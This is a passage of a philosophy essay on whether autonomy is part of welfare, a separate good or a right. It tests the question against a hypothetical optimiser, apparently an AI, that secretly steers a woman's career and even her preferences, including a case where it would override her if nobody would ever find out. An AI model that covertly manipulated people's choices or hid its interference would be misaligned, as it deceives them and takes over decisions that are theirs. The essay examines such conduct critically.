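Status quo bias seems to explain a substantial part, but not all, of the 39-point rise in support for the machine between Nozick's scenario and Weijers's final one. An earlier run of Weijers's experiment allows a rough estimate. When the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) thought he should connect, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) without that detail. Balancing the status quo therefore raised support by about 12 points. The bias may account for more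 of the rise than that, because asking about a stranger probably removes some of it too.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that status quo bias best explains the usual answer. He later concluded, more cautiously, that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) cites risk aversion as well as status quo bias.

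Only one comparison bears directly on autonomy. In the earlier run, Weijers told students that the stranger "still made autonomous decisions" inside the machine, and 60 per cent supported connecting. In the later run, he told 77 students that the decisions only felt autonomous, and 55 per cent supported connecting. A gap that small could easily be chance, so we can learn almost nothing about autonomy by itself from these experiments.

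Rowland's experiment was closer in design to Ruth's case. He asked people to compare two equally happy lives, one real and one in the machine, and over 90 per cent said a stranger should choose the real one, but he gave them no way to say that the lives were equally good. The comparison also has what philosophers call the freebie problem. If the two lives feel the same, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Similarly, preferring Ruth's chosen life when the happiness is equal shows at most that autonomy has some weight, perhaps very little. To find out how much, we would have to measure what people would give up for it, as experiments on paying for control try to do.

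### Wanting what is left

Someone has an adaptive preference when she comes to prefer what she has because the alternatives are unavailable. Enoch begins with the fox who stops wanting the grapes once he finds he can't reach them. Adapting is often harmless, and a man of forty who still minded not being a professional footballer would be better off doing it. Knutzen discusses a worse case, Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests of her own. Nobody is threatening her and she is proud to serve him, so she is doing well if judged by her own satisfaction.

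Enoch argues that a person's adaptive preferences are less autonomous when injustice has shaped them. He thinks this affects both how much satisfying them adds to her well-being and how strong the reasons are against interfering.

It isn't obvious what his argument implies about a kindly optimiser. Suppose Ruth had dreamed of surveying in Antarctica. The optimiser predicts she would be happier by the harbour, so it gets the Antarctic programme to stop recruiting, and two years later she says she never liked the cold. Nobody has oppressed her in the usual sense. To call this unjust, we would have to say she had some claim to make the choice herself, which would rely on a right to decide as well as on welfare.

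An optimiser that can shape what Ruth endorses makes adaptive preferences much harder to detect. If we check whether she is happy, whether she got what she wanted, and whether she would still approve if she knew everything, the optimiser can arrange for her to pass all three checks. It could spend decades preparing her not to mind, at ninety, that she never went to Antarctica. Changing her wishes may also be much easier than satisfying them. If the optimiser could make her dislike snow, and it aimed at satisfaction with no limits on its methods, it would have little reason to send her there.

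Sumner's autonomy condition should rule this out, but we can't apply it without an account of autonomy, which he doesn't give. Wall can handle the case better because he can say that Ruth lost a worthwhile option, whatever she now thinks of it. But he also judges options partly by how well they fit a person's outlook, and the optimiser can improve the fit by changing the outlook. To rule that out, he needs his separate point that a person isn't leading her life on her own terms if someone else is directing her faculties.

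### What a unit of autonomy is worth

Some people who count autonomy as part of welfare accept that enough happiness could make up for losing it. James Griffin wrote that he would want to stay his own master even if a "personal despot" could give him more desirable experiences, at least as long as the despot's record wasn't much better than his own. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) asks how much better the despot's record would have to be.

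Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's chosen life has 70 units of happiness and 10 of autonomy, and her arranged life has 90 of happiness and 2 of autonomy. If a unit of autonomy is worth *w* units of happiness and nothing else differs, the chosen life is better for her when

70 + 10*w* > 90 + 2*w*, that is, when *w* > 2.5.

She would give up 8 units of autonomy to gain 20 of happiness. If each unit of autonomy is worth 3 of happiness, her own life scores 100 and the arranged life 96. If it is worth 2, her own life scores 90 and the arranged life 94. At 2.5 both score 95, and someone who cares only about her welfare has no reason to prefer either.

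A better optimiser might raise Ruth's happiness to 95. The break-even point is then 25 ÷ 8, or about 3.1, so the arranged life is better for her even if a unit of autonomy is worth 3. Whatever fixed value *w* has, an optimiser that can keep making her happier can eventually make the arranged life better for her.

The value of a unit of autonomy may not be fixed, though. Wall suggests that beyond some point more autonomy may not benefit us. If autonomy above 6 units adds nothing to Ruth's welfare, she loses only 4 useful units, and each must be worth more than 5 units of happiness for her own life to be better for her. But the last few units may matter far more than the rest, as the last few litres of water do to someone in a desert. On Sumner's theory, more happiness may not make up for lost autonomy at all, because if 2 units of autonomy are too few for Ruth's happiness to count as authentic,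 her 90 units of happiness don't count as welfare.

There may also be no correct value of *w*. Wall follows Nozick in thinking that some goods have no precise ranking, so several different mixes of them could be equally reasonable. An optimiser then can't find the best life for Ruth, because there isn't one, and she makes her life her own by settling on one of these mixes. This gives even a perfectly informed optimiser another reason to let her choose, but only when no option is clearly better. The optimiser could still steer her away from a clearly worse life, which might mean she has to give up the damp house.

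### People who would rather not choose

Tom hates making decisions. His sister picks his flats and holidays, and he would gladly let an optimiser make the rest of his choices. If he knows what he is giving up and nobody has talked him into it, Sumner's view gives little reason to think he would be worse off, whereas Wall's view implies that he would be worse off in at least one respect.

It is strange to say that something is good for Tom when he doesn't care about it. Sumner complained that the classical hedonists overrode people's authority to decide which goods to pursue in their own lives. The same complaint seems to apply to Wall, and it is more awkward for him because he thinks people should lead their lives on their own terms.

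Wall answers that hardly anyone sets out to be autonomous. People pursue careers, raise children and row, and they become autonomous through the way they do these things. So Tom isn't unusual in being indifferent to autonomy as a goal. An objectivist can add that we already accept, for other goods, that a person's own attitude doesn't settle how well her life is going. The deferential wife is an example, if she is missing something despite her pride.

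An objectivist also doesn't have to say that Tom should run his own life. Wall suspects that people benefit more from autonomy if they value it. Suppose a unit of autonomy is worth 3 units of happiness to people who value it, as Ruth does, and 2 to people who don't, like Tom. Given the same two lives, Ruth does better choosing for herself and Tom does better with the optimiser. Tom still loses some of the benefit of autonomy, but he gains more in happiness.

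If the arranged life would raise Tom's happiness only from 70 to 80, however, it would be worse for him overall, with a welfare of 84 rather than 90. An optimiser concerned only with his welfare should then refuse to take over. If his sister's help reduced his autonomy too much, the optimiser might even have a reason to stop her helping and leave him to find his own flat.

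## Autonomy as a good separate from welfare

An optimiser that maximises only Ruth's welfare will run her life whenever doing so would make her better off. Some philosophers and economists think an outcome is better if people shape their own lives in it, even if nobody's welfare is higher.

### Giving up welfare for a cause

In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) argued that we can look at a person in terms of her welfare, which he calls well-being, or in terms of her agency. Agency, in his sense, concerns whatever goals she has, including those that have nothing to do with her own good. Sen holds that each perspective covers something the other leaves out.

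In *Standard of Living*, Sen illustrates the difference with people who make sacrifices. Someone who fights successfully for a cause at great personal cost, perhaps even dying for it, may achieve a great deal as an agent without a matching gain in well-being. Helping someone often makes the helper feel better, which Sen calls sympathy and includes in the helper's own well-being. He calls it commitment when a person decides to help even though, on balance, it does her no good.

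Suppose Marta gives up selling boats and spends ten years getting a polluted estuary cleaned up. If watching the fish die would have made her more miserable than the campaign did, she acted in her own interest. If she would have been happier selling boats, and knew it, she gave up some of her own welfare for the estuary.

A desire theorist might deny that Marta gave up any welfare. She wanted a clean estuary more than an easy life, and she got it, so perhaps her life went better for her. But this reply makes successful self-sacrifice almost impossible. A soldier who dies to save his friends would count as having benefited, because he got what he most wanted. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about the person's own life towards welfare, and so accept Sen's point that people have aims beyond their own welfare.

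It doesn't follow that Marta's success adds a further good to the world. The clean estuary benefits swimmers and anyone who eats the fish, and a welfarist can count all of that. To test whether her success has any value beyond these benefits, suppose an optimiser cleans the estuary in a week and Marta goes on selling boats. She has achieved her goal in Sen's wide sense, since the water is clean, but she didn't bring it about. She would lose agency in the narrower sense, which requires what happens to depend on her own decisions.

 

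Marta would probably still be delighted. People who care about a cause usually want it to succeed more than they want to be the ones who make it succeed, so her case is weak evidence that taking part has value of its own. It is better evidence that an optimiser shouldn't get her to drop the campaign because selling boats would be better for her. Doing so would treat her welfare as the only thing she was entitled to care about.

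### Choosing from more than one option

Some of Sen's other cases are more relevant to Ruth. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen imagines that Natasha would choose to go out for the evening, but authoritarian guardians order her to go before she can decide. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom.

Standard economics has trouble accounting for the value of having a choice. Economists describe a shopper's opportunities by her budget set, which contains every combination of goods she can afford. If everything in the set disappears except her favourite combination, standard theory treats her as no worse off. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, questions this with the example of fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only someone who could have eaten can fast. He therefore suggests describing what a person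 does partly by the alternatives she had. Choosing *x* from a set of options *S* is then written *x*/*S*. If the set shrinks to *T*, she can still choose *x*, but only as *x*/*T*, which may be worth less. Sen adds that he might read *The Times* when he could read any paper, but pick a different one if the government tried to make everyone read *The Times*.

This notation lets us say that Ruth has lost something, but not why a larger set is better. The philosopher Thomas Hurka offered an explanation in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987). He thinks of agency as making things true by carrying out one's intentions. Suppose Ruth could be a nurse, a cook or a surveyor, and she chooses to be a surveyor. She has made it true that she is a surveyor and that she isn't a nurse or a cook. If surveying had been the only job open to her, she would still have made it true that she is a surveyor, but her circumstances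 would have ruled out the other two jobs. So she realises more agency by choosing from three jobs than by taking the only one, even if she ends up in the same job and enjoys it just as much.

The argument shows that more options can mean more agency, but not that the additional agency is worth much. It also seems to count redundant options as adding agency. If a hundred firms offered Ruth identical jobs, she would reject ninety-nine of them by taking one, but nobody thinks this would make her much more autonomous. A defender could count only options that differ in ways that matter, but would then have to say which differences matter.

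G. A. Cohen made a related complaint, reported by Pettit (2001), that Sen has an "athletic" image of people, in which life is valuable only so far as they actively choose most of what happens in it. Pettit thinks the criticism would be damaging if accurate. People benefit from clean water without choosing it each morning, and it would be odd for an optimiser to make them choose it just to give them more agency.

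It is also unclear what Hurka's argument implies about the second advertisement, which the optimiser had ready in case Ruth ignored the first. She answered the first, so her own decision made her a surveyor, and one could say that the unused backup took nothing away from that decision. But judged by what would have happened if she had ignored the first advertisement, her decision settled very little.

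### Freedom as such

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks freedom has value that we can't reduce to the value of particular options. Garnett explains a distinction that philosophers and economists have taken from Carter. The *specific* value of liberty is the value of being free to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross the street. Its *non-specific* value is its value simply as liberty.

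Carter defended the idea that freedom is valuable as such in *The independent value of freedom*, first published in 1995, and explains it in an interview, Carter and Costella's *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). He began by asking why anyone wants to know how free a person is overall. If we cared only whether Ruth could be a surveyor, join a rowing club and so on, we would only need to ask about each of these. We have a reason to ask how much freedom she has in total only if freedom is valuable as such.

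Carter concludes that we have to measure overall freedom without considering how good the options are. If we gave Ruth more points for being free to survey than for being free to count pebbles, we would be measuring the value of surveying and calling it freedom. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka argued that talk of overall freedom is redundant, because the value of specific freedoms already covers everything. Carter agrees that this is true of measures based on the value of the options, but replies that they considered only measures of that kind. His own measure uses the physical dimensions of the actions available to a person.

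On Carter's measure, Ruth gains freedom even if the optimiser adds a job that no rational person would take, because she can do more things than before. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) sets out five conditions that he thinks should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that together they lead to a paradox. One is that a set of options has some of this value if rational people could differ about which option is best. Another is that adding an option every rational person would rank last doesn't increase this value. Carter could reject the condition about bad options, but he would then have to say that the terrible job gives Ruth something worth having.

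Pellegrino rejects Carter's view more directly. He thinks that freedom adds no value of its own, but that some actions lose their value if people don't perform them freely. Handing over money at gunpoint isn't generous, for example, but it doesn't follow that the freedom to keep the money was a further good alongside the generosity. An optimiser built on this view would protect Ruth's freedom where the value of her actions depended on it, and would treat closing off the pebbles as no loss.

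Even if Carter is right, he may not have shown that freedom has final value. Something can be valuable as such because it is useful in general, as owning many tools is useful when you don't know what will break. An optimiser that could foresee every repair would need to provide only the right tools. Freedom in Carter's sense is also different from autonomy. It depends on which actions other people make impossible, so Ruth's optimiser may have increased her freedom by getting the rowing club to drop its waiting list. The optimiser could give her an enormous range of options and still steer her to the one it preferred.

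### Promoting everyone's autonomy

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, thinks people are wrong to treat autonomy as a reason to reject the theory. A consequentialist can want outcomes with more autonomy, just as she can want outcomes with more happiness.

Chappell's autonomy consequentialist rejects paternalism and defers to what people ultimately want for their own lives, even when they are being imprudent, rather than to any theory of what is good for them. Suppose Ruth at thirty mildly wants to spend her savings on a boat, but at seventy she will strongly want the money. Adding up her desires over a lifetime would favour saving, but the autonomy consequentialist would let her buy the boat.

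The optimiser should also exclude what other people want for Ruth. Chappell describes a young man who wants to leave a traditional religious community where everyone else wants him to stay. Their wishes carry no weight, however loving or widely shared, because they are about *his* life. The same rule presumably excludes the optimiser's own view of what Ruth should do.

Other people's wishes about their own lives still count. If the young man's departure would trigger a magical curse that painfully killed the rest of the community, they could reasonably want not to die, and Chappell thinks an autonomy consequentialist might then advise him to stay. After removing the preferences that don't count, we promote the satisfaction of everyone's remaining preferences.

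Chappell applies this to the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Many people say that respect for autonomy forbids pushing him, because he should decide what happens to his body. Chappell replies that the five also have views about what happens to *their* bodies. Pushing the man gives five people the future they want for themselves, rather than just one, so Chappell thinks that valuing autonomy favours pushing.

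Acting on the man still differs from letting the trolley hit the five. Chappell doesn't deny this, but he thinks the difference is about who causes what, and that caring about autonomy doesn't explain why it should matter. The result is the same if autonomy is about making decisions rather than having preferences satisfied, because the trolley would end five people's ability to make any more decisions.

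He thinks there is a strong practical case for giving everyone a right not to be killed or used without permission, because killing one person to save five may work in theory but undermine both autonomy and well-being in practice. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should push each other off bridges. He sees less reason to give people a right to have others ensure that everything goes as they wish with their bodies, since that right would be hard to satisfy.

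On Chappell's view, an optimiser that secretly gives Ruth the job, the house and the friends she wants has failed her only if she also wanted to find them herself. If she wanted only to have them, it has satisfied her preferences about her life. Hurka would say that she could have lost some agency in either case.

### Better for whom?

Many people find it hard to see how an outcome could be better without being better *for* anyone. If Ruth is exactly as well off in the arranged life, and so is everybody else, the supposed loss doesn't seem to be a loss to anyone.

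The philosopher Larry Temkin calls the principle behind this objection "the Slogan". It holds that one outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect. One well-known counterexample is Derek Parfit's case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, with a better start. Waiting would not have made the child she has better off, since that child would never have existed, but it still seems that waiting would have been better.

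This is a problem for the Slogan but not for welfarism. A welfarist can say that waiting is better because the later child would have had more welfare, without appealing to any other good. Temkin's own example, an afterlife in which the wicked fare better than the saints, is more useful. He thinks this would be bad in one respect even if it were worse for nobody. If he is right, something besides welfare can make an outcome worse. But people who don't share his intuition about desert won't be persuaded, and even those who do may doubt that autonomy also matters apart from welfare.

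Another reply is that the loss does belong to Ruth, who didn't shape her own life, even if her welfare is no lower for it. Sen's distinction helps here, because we can ask how well Marta did as an agent without asking how much she benefited. On this reply, "better for someone" is ambiguous, and the objection works only if the phrase always refers to welfare. The two sides disagree about whether it does.

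This is more convincing for some people than for others. Ruth might care about having found her own way, but Tom, who hates making decisions, does not. Suppose he chooses his own flats and hates every viewing, but gets enough pleasure elsewhere that his welfare is the same as if his sister had chosen. On Hurka's argument, the outcome where Tom chooses contains more agency, so it is better in that respect if agency is a separate good. Yet Tom, his sister and the estate agents might all prefer that his sister choose, and it seems strange to insist that the outcome where he chooses is better for Tom's sake. Chappell avoids this problem, because deferring to Tom means letting his sister choose.

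Imaginary beings without welfare could provide a purer test. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, distinguishes a morality of promoting welfare from a morality of respecting rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. He asks whether there could be beings who are owed only respect. If so, taking over such a being's life might matter even though nothing is good or bad for it. But since we would owe the being respect, this would support a right to decide at least as well as it supports a separate good.

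The objection therefore makes the view harder to accept but doesn't refute it. Anyone who gives autonomy its own weight must be willing to accept some loss of welfare for it, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have argued formally that such views can rank one outcome above another even when it is worse for everyone.

### Counting the same thing twice

If autonomy is already part of welfare, giving it a separate value may count it twice. In the earlier invented example, Ruth had 10 units of autonomy in the chosen life and 2 in the arranged one. With each unit worth 2 units of happiness, her welfare was 90 in the chosen life and 94 in the arranged one. Now suppose each unit of autonomy also makes the outcome better by 1, apart from its contribution to her welfare. The totals become 100 and 96, so the chosen life is now better. Which life the optimiser should choose therefore depends on whether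 autonomy should be given this separate value.

Sen's treatment of fasting shows how double counting could happen. We can list choosing as one of the valuable things a person does, or we can describe each thing she does as chosen from certain alternatives. Sen regards the difference as largely a matter of formal representation, so someone who did both and added up the results would count the same freedom twice.

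But the same thing can be valuable in two ways. A beautiful garden might be good for its owner and also be worth preserving after she has died. To show that valuing autonomy separately from welfare doesn't count it twice, a defender needs cases where autonomy makes an outcome better without adding to anyone's welfare. Marta's campaign is the obvious candidate, because she directed her own life in a way that left her worse off. A welfarist who counts autonomy as part of welfare will answer that Marta did benefit from directing her life, but lost more in other ways.

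The charge is hardest for Chappell to answer, because what he calls autonomy is very close to what a desire theorist calls welfare, the satisfaction of a person's desires about her own life. The two differ in cases like Ruth's boat, where she goes against her own later wishes. Hurka's kind of agency is easier to distinguish from welfare, but it is harder to see why anyone should want more of it when it does nobody any good.

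### Overriding one person to protect several

Suppose Ruth has left nursing college. If she had stayed, she would have become the nurse on a small island, and five elderly people there could have kept living in their own homes. Without a nurse, they will have to move to a mainland institution that decides when they eat and sleep. Ruth doesn't want to be a nurse, but the optimiser could change her mind by arranging a few encouraging placements.

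To use invented numbers, steering Ruth takes 8 units of autonomy from her and saves 3 for each of the five islanders, 15 in total. If welfare is equal either way, an optimiser that promotes autonomy should steer her. It also can't dismiss the islanders' wishes as meddling, because a wish to stay in one's own home is about one's own life, unlike a wish that Ruth should become a nurse.

The optimiser should first look for a way to avoid the conflict, such as finding someone who would love the job. A more capable optimiser will find such solutions more often, but if there isn't one, on this view it should override Ruth.

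The optimiser could treat deliberate interference as especially bad. Sen suggests that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may deserve special weight, beyond the freedom the victim loses. If this adds 10 to the loss from steering Ruth, the total is 18, and the optimiser should leave her alone. But suppose five other optimisers are each about to steer someone in the same way, and the first can stop them only by steering Ruth. Steering her would then cause 18 units of loss and prevent 90. The extra weight makes the optimiser more reluctant to commit a violation for the islanders, but more willing to commit one to prevent several others.

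Sen sees an advantage in weighing violations like this, because a rule that only forbids interference never requires anyone to defend a person whose freedom is under attack. That is odd if the freedom is worth protecting. Defenders of such constraints reply that Ruth's claim against being overridden isn't a quantity to maximise.

Chappell's practical reasons for rights would restrain the optimiser in many cases. If people knew that it might redirect any of them whenever the total gains exceeded the losses, they would find it harder to make plans. Suppose each of 1,000 people lost only 0.01 units of autonomy as a result. The total loss would be 10 units, which is more than the 7 gained by steering Ruth, so the optimiser should promise to leave people alone and keep the promise. But this reason depends on people finding out. If the optimiser could be certain that nobody ever would, it would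 steer Ruth into nursing to gain the 7 units.

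## Autonomy as a right to decide

An optimiser that maximises autonomy in the world will steer Ruth into nursing if doing so protects enough autonomy on the island. Ruth could accept the calculation and still object that her career was hers to decide. Philosophers who side with her treat respect for autonomy as something people owe each other. On their view, an optimiser can wrong Ruth by imposing a good outcome on her, even if imposing it makes the outcome no worse.

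### Kant and Nozick

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat people merely as means. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't possibly agree to this, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it. Ruth couldn't have agreed to each of the optimiser's hidden steps either, because asking her would have revealed them. She could have agreed in advance to some steering she wouldn't notice, but the optimiser never asked her.

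Kant also objected to unselfish interference. In a 1793 essay he wrote that a benevolent government that treats its subjects like children and decides for them how to be happy is the worst despotism imaginable. But by autonomy Kant meant moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from personal autonomy, the capacity to decide on a course of action in one's life and pursue it. Ruth could have full moral autonomy while somebody else picked her career.

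In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick draws on Kant to argue that rights limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of minimising violations of rights. He imagines a mob that will rampage through a town unless someone punishes a man for a crime he didn't commit. If our goal were to minimise violations, we should punish him, because the mob would violate many more rights. Nozick objects that there are only separate people, each with one life to lead, so when we sacrifice one of them for the rest, the others' gains don't make up for his loss.

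This explains why the optimiser shouldn't steer Ruth for the islanders' sake, but not why it shouldn't arrange her life for her own sake. If it did, she would get all the benefits, and nobody would be sacrificing her for anyone else. To object to that, Nozick needs his further, more tentative suggestion that people are inviolable because they can shape their lives according to some overall idea of how to live.

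### Feinberg's sovereign adults

Darwall (2006) points out in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that "autonomy" originally meant the right of a state to run its own affairs, and that English speakers began applying it to individuals only in the nineteenth century. A country that governs itself badly is still sovereign, and a neighbour that invaded it to improve its drainage would violate its sovereignty even if the drainage improved. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg takes the comparison with states seriously and argues that a competent adult has the same kind of authority over her body and private life.

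Feinberg doesn't weigh this authority against the person's own good. Grill, in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, describes Feinberg as holding that a person's own good cannot count as a reason for limiting her liberty. On this view, Ruth's gain in welfare gives the optimiser no reason to restrict her, whether she would gain 20 units or 2,000.

Feinberg protects only choices that are voluntary enough, though, so a small difference in how voluntary a choice is can have an oddly large effect. If Ruth sets off to swim across the harbour at night and is slightly too drunk for her choice to count as voluntary, her safety is an excellent reason to stop her, but it would be no reason at all if she had had one drink fewer.

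Ruth's optimiser also crossed no obvious border, since nothing it rearranged belonged to her. People change each other's options all the time without invading anyone, as when a neighbour opens a bakery. If Ruth has a right against what the optimiser did, it has to be a right that others not take over her decisions, by whatever means, rather than a right that they leave her surroundings alone.

### Telling people to back off

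Darwall distinguishes autonomy as a benefit to a person from autonomy as something she can demand. He imagines a middle-aged woman whose parents urge her to eat her broccoli. She could tell them that she will be better off if they let her choose her own food, which is a reason based on her welfare and would apply to anyone in a position to help. Or she could tell them to back off. This demand gives *them* a reason to stop that comes from her authority to make it, whether or not stopping would do any good.

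The parents might conclude that pestering their daughter about her diet is best for her, even after counting the value of her independence. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but his main objection is that they would already have failed to respect her by treating her diet as a question for them to settle.

Darwall allows that parents may be guided by welfare alone when a child is small enough. On his account, a person has the standing to decide for herself because she can make demands of others and be held accountable for meeting theirs. That standing doesn't depend on how her abilities compare with those of whoever wants to help, so a grown woman keeps the right to choose her own dinner even if her parents are nutritionists. For the same reason, an optimiser can't claim a parent's authority over an adult just because it is as far ahead of her as parents are of a toddler.

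Like Nozick's rights, her demand limits what you yourself may do. It gives you a reason not to interfere with her even if, as in one of Darwall's cases, seeing you do it would shock someone else out of doing the same to another person.

Ruth can't demand anything of the optimiser because she doesn't know about it, but others may be able to do so for her. Darwall thinks that anyone in the moral community can blame the interfering parents, and that others may be able to press the daughter's own claim on her behalf. It is less clear whether the optimiser can receive a demand at all. Darwall thinks we address demands only to free and rational agents, who can recognise a claim and be accountable for respecting it. If the optimiser isn't such an agent, Ruth's claim must be against whoever built it or switched it on.

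Darwall also gives a reason to think that knowing better doesn't confer authority. When we form beliefs, we are trying to match the world, so we should trust a witness only as far as she is reliable. Darwall reads G. E. Moore as holding that deciding what to do is likewise just a matter of finding out which outcome is most valuable. If that were so, Ruth should defer to the optimiser about her career as she defers to a thermometer about the temperature. Darwall thinks this view leaves out the reasons that come from people's authority to make claims on each other. He connects the modern right to autonomy with Kant by arguing that anyone who claims this right has to assume that people's wills have such authority, independently of the value of what they choose.

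A consequentialist can avoid the conclusion by denying that people can demand autonomy as a right, even if she wants them to have it. This is consistent, but she would also have to give up some of her reactions to being managed. If she resented the optimiser for managing her, and thought it owed her an apology rather than better results, she would be assuming the authority she says nobody has.

### Whether the truth can be an insult

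Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both try to explain what is insulting about paternalism. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, sets out and criticises their accounts. Shiffrin thinks A treats B paternalistically when A's behaviour meets four conditions:

- It aims to affect B, or the area in which B may properly act.
- It substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's.
- It concerns B's own interests, or matters that are properly under B's control.
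- A does it on the grounds that A's judgement or agency is in some respect better than B's, or likely to be.

On this definition, A can act paternalistically without interfering with anything that belongs to B. Fox gives the example of Angus, who is trying to give up smoking and whose resolve is weakest in the first week. Each morning his brother Malcolm buys every carton of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Fox thinks Malcolm doesn't violate Angus's rights but still treats him like a child, because he bypasses Angus instead of talking to him.

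Ruth's optimiser does what Malcolm does, on a much larger scale. Anyone who thinks it violates her rights must disagree with Fox about Malcolm and hold that people have a right against others taking over their decisions, even by buying things legally. This right is broad, but it could still be weak in Malcolm's case, since a week without one brand of cigarettes is a small thing and Angus wanted to quit.

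Quong's definition is narrower. The paternalist must be trying to improve B's welfare, interests or values, and must be motivated by a low opinion of B's ability to advance them in the situation, assuming B has the relevant information. Quong thinks paternalism demeans B by treating her as someone who can't rationally pursue her own good. Often the paternalist also treats her as having a lower status than his.

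This explanation faces a problem if the optimiser's low assessment of a person's judgement is correct. Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, asks what could be morally objectionable about believing that someone is likely to choose irrationally if the belief is true and the evidence supports it. People aren't entitled to have others think well of their judgement when it is bad. They also don't feel demeaned when they learn that a computer plays chess better than they do.

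The optimiser may think Ruth is rational but unaware of which firms have dull managers. Quong's condition assumes that she already has the relevant information, so an optimiser that managed her career only because she lacked it would not be paternalistic on his definition. Quong could answer that if she lacked only information, the optimiser could have told her about the managers. By arranging things behind her back, it suggested that it didn't trust her to use the information.

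Shiffrin's explanation holds up better. She thinks a paternalist may fail to respect a person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or her legitimate control over what is hers. A far superior optimiser could be right about the limits of Ruth's capacities, but that doesn't settle whether it may judge or act for her. Ruth's neighbour may be a much better gardener than she is, but that doesn't entitle him to dig up her roses without her permission and plant something more suitable. Fox reports that Enoch's considered view is that the wrong in unjustified paternalism also lies in the action, because we sometimes have reason not to act on beliefs about other people's deficiencies. Similarly, a juror who has seen damning evidence that the judge ruled out may be right to believe it but wrong to convict on it.

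Fox doubts that paternalism carries any special insult, since a burglar also treats his victim as someone whose rights don't matter. He thinks paternalism is in one respect less insulting, because someone who interferes with you for your own sake at least recognises that you matter. An impartial utilitarian who interferes with people to maximise total utility might make you happier without caring about you at all, and some optimisers would be like that. If Fox is right, Ruth has more to resent if the optimiser interfered only to increase total welfare than if it acted for her sake.

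Nicolas Cornell goes further than Shiffrin and Quong, and holds that paternalism is impermissible to the extent that it expresses something insulting. But an optimiser that Ruth never notices does not seem to express anything to her. If the insult were all that made paternalism wrong, the optimiser could wrong her less by hiding its interference more carefully.

### "You would have agreed"

If Ruth confronted the optimiser, it could tell her that she would have agreed to everything, and that might well be true. Similarly, under Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

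People often find this kind of answer convincing. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent for a transfusion, but it seems enough that she would have given it. In another case, you are about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. We share no language, so I can't warn you in time, and I hold you back. You are actively refusing, but you would change your mind if you knew about the bridge.

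But consent is a power, and it is strange to think that a power can have its effect when nobody has used it. Enoch compares a thirsty person who learns that there *would* have been water under other conditions. He also sets out what he calls the transitivity argument against hypothetical consent, which for the unconscious patient goes like this:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
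2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

If the argument succeeds, the optimiser adds nothing by telling Ruth that she would have agreed. She would have agreed because surveying suits her, so this only repeats that surveying suits her.

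Enoch accepts the first four steps but rejects the move to the fifth. He draws an analogy with explanations in chemistry. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but different structures could make it soluble. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible if and only if she would have consented, then it matters whether she would have consented, but not why.

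This reply works better for some conditions than for others. We can ask what the patient would have said if she had been conscious, or what you would have done if you had known about the bridge, without considering the reasons. Enoch thinks the reply may fail if we ask what someone would have agreed to if he had been *rational*, because we may then be asking what there is good reason to agree to. An optimiser that keeps improving an imaginary Ruth until she agrees with it may also be working out what there is good reason to agree to, rather than what Ruth would agree to.

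Enoch then imagines another unconscious patient, a committed Christian Scientist who would have refused the blood on religious grounds. We can suppose that surviving would be just as good for her as for the original patient. Enoch isn't sure whether the doctor may treat her, but he is sure that treating her is more problematic than treating the original patient. A third patient would have refused only because he is afraid of needles, and Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him. This man doesn't identify with his fear and might be glad to lose it, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is, so giving her the transfusion would be a kind of assault on her self.

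These cases are about non-alienation, the fit between a person's life and her deep commitments. In Enoch's example of sovereignty, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He appreciates the concern, but sometimes he insists, because it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy because the decision was his and he had made it, even though none of his deep commitments depends on the salt.

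Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation but never the concern for sovereignty. If he has asked for the salt, what he would have asked for under other conditions is irrelevant. The same is true, much more seriously, of sex, which is not made permissible after someone has refused by any claim that she would have agreed under other conditions. Enoch also thinks that a dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deep commitments but gave them no say would still be a dictatorship.

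The two concerns can even conflict. Enoch imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, facing death, gives in to temptation and asks for a blood transfusion. It seems clear to Enoch that we should give it to him, and he mentions sovereignty as one possible reason. An optimiser that considered only the man's deep commitments would have a reason to refuse.

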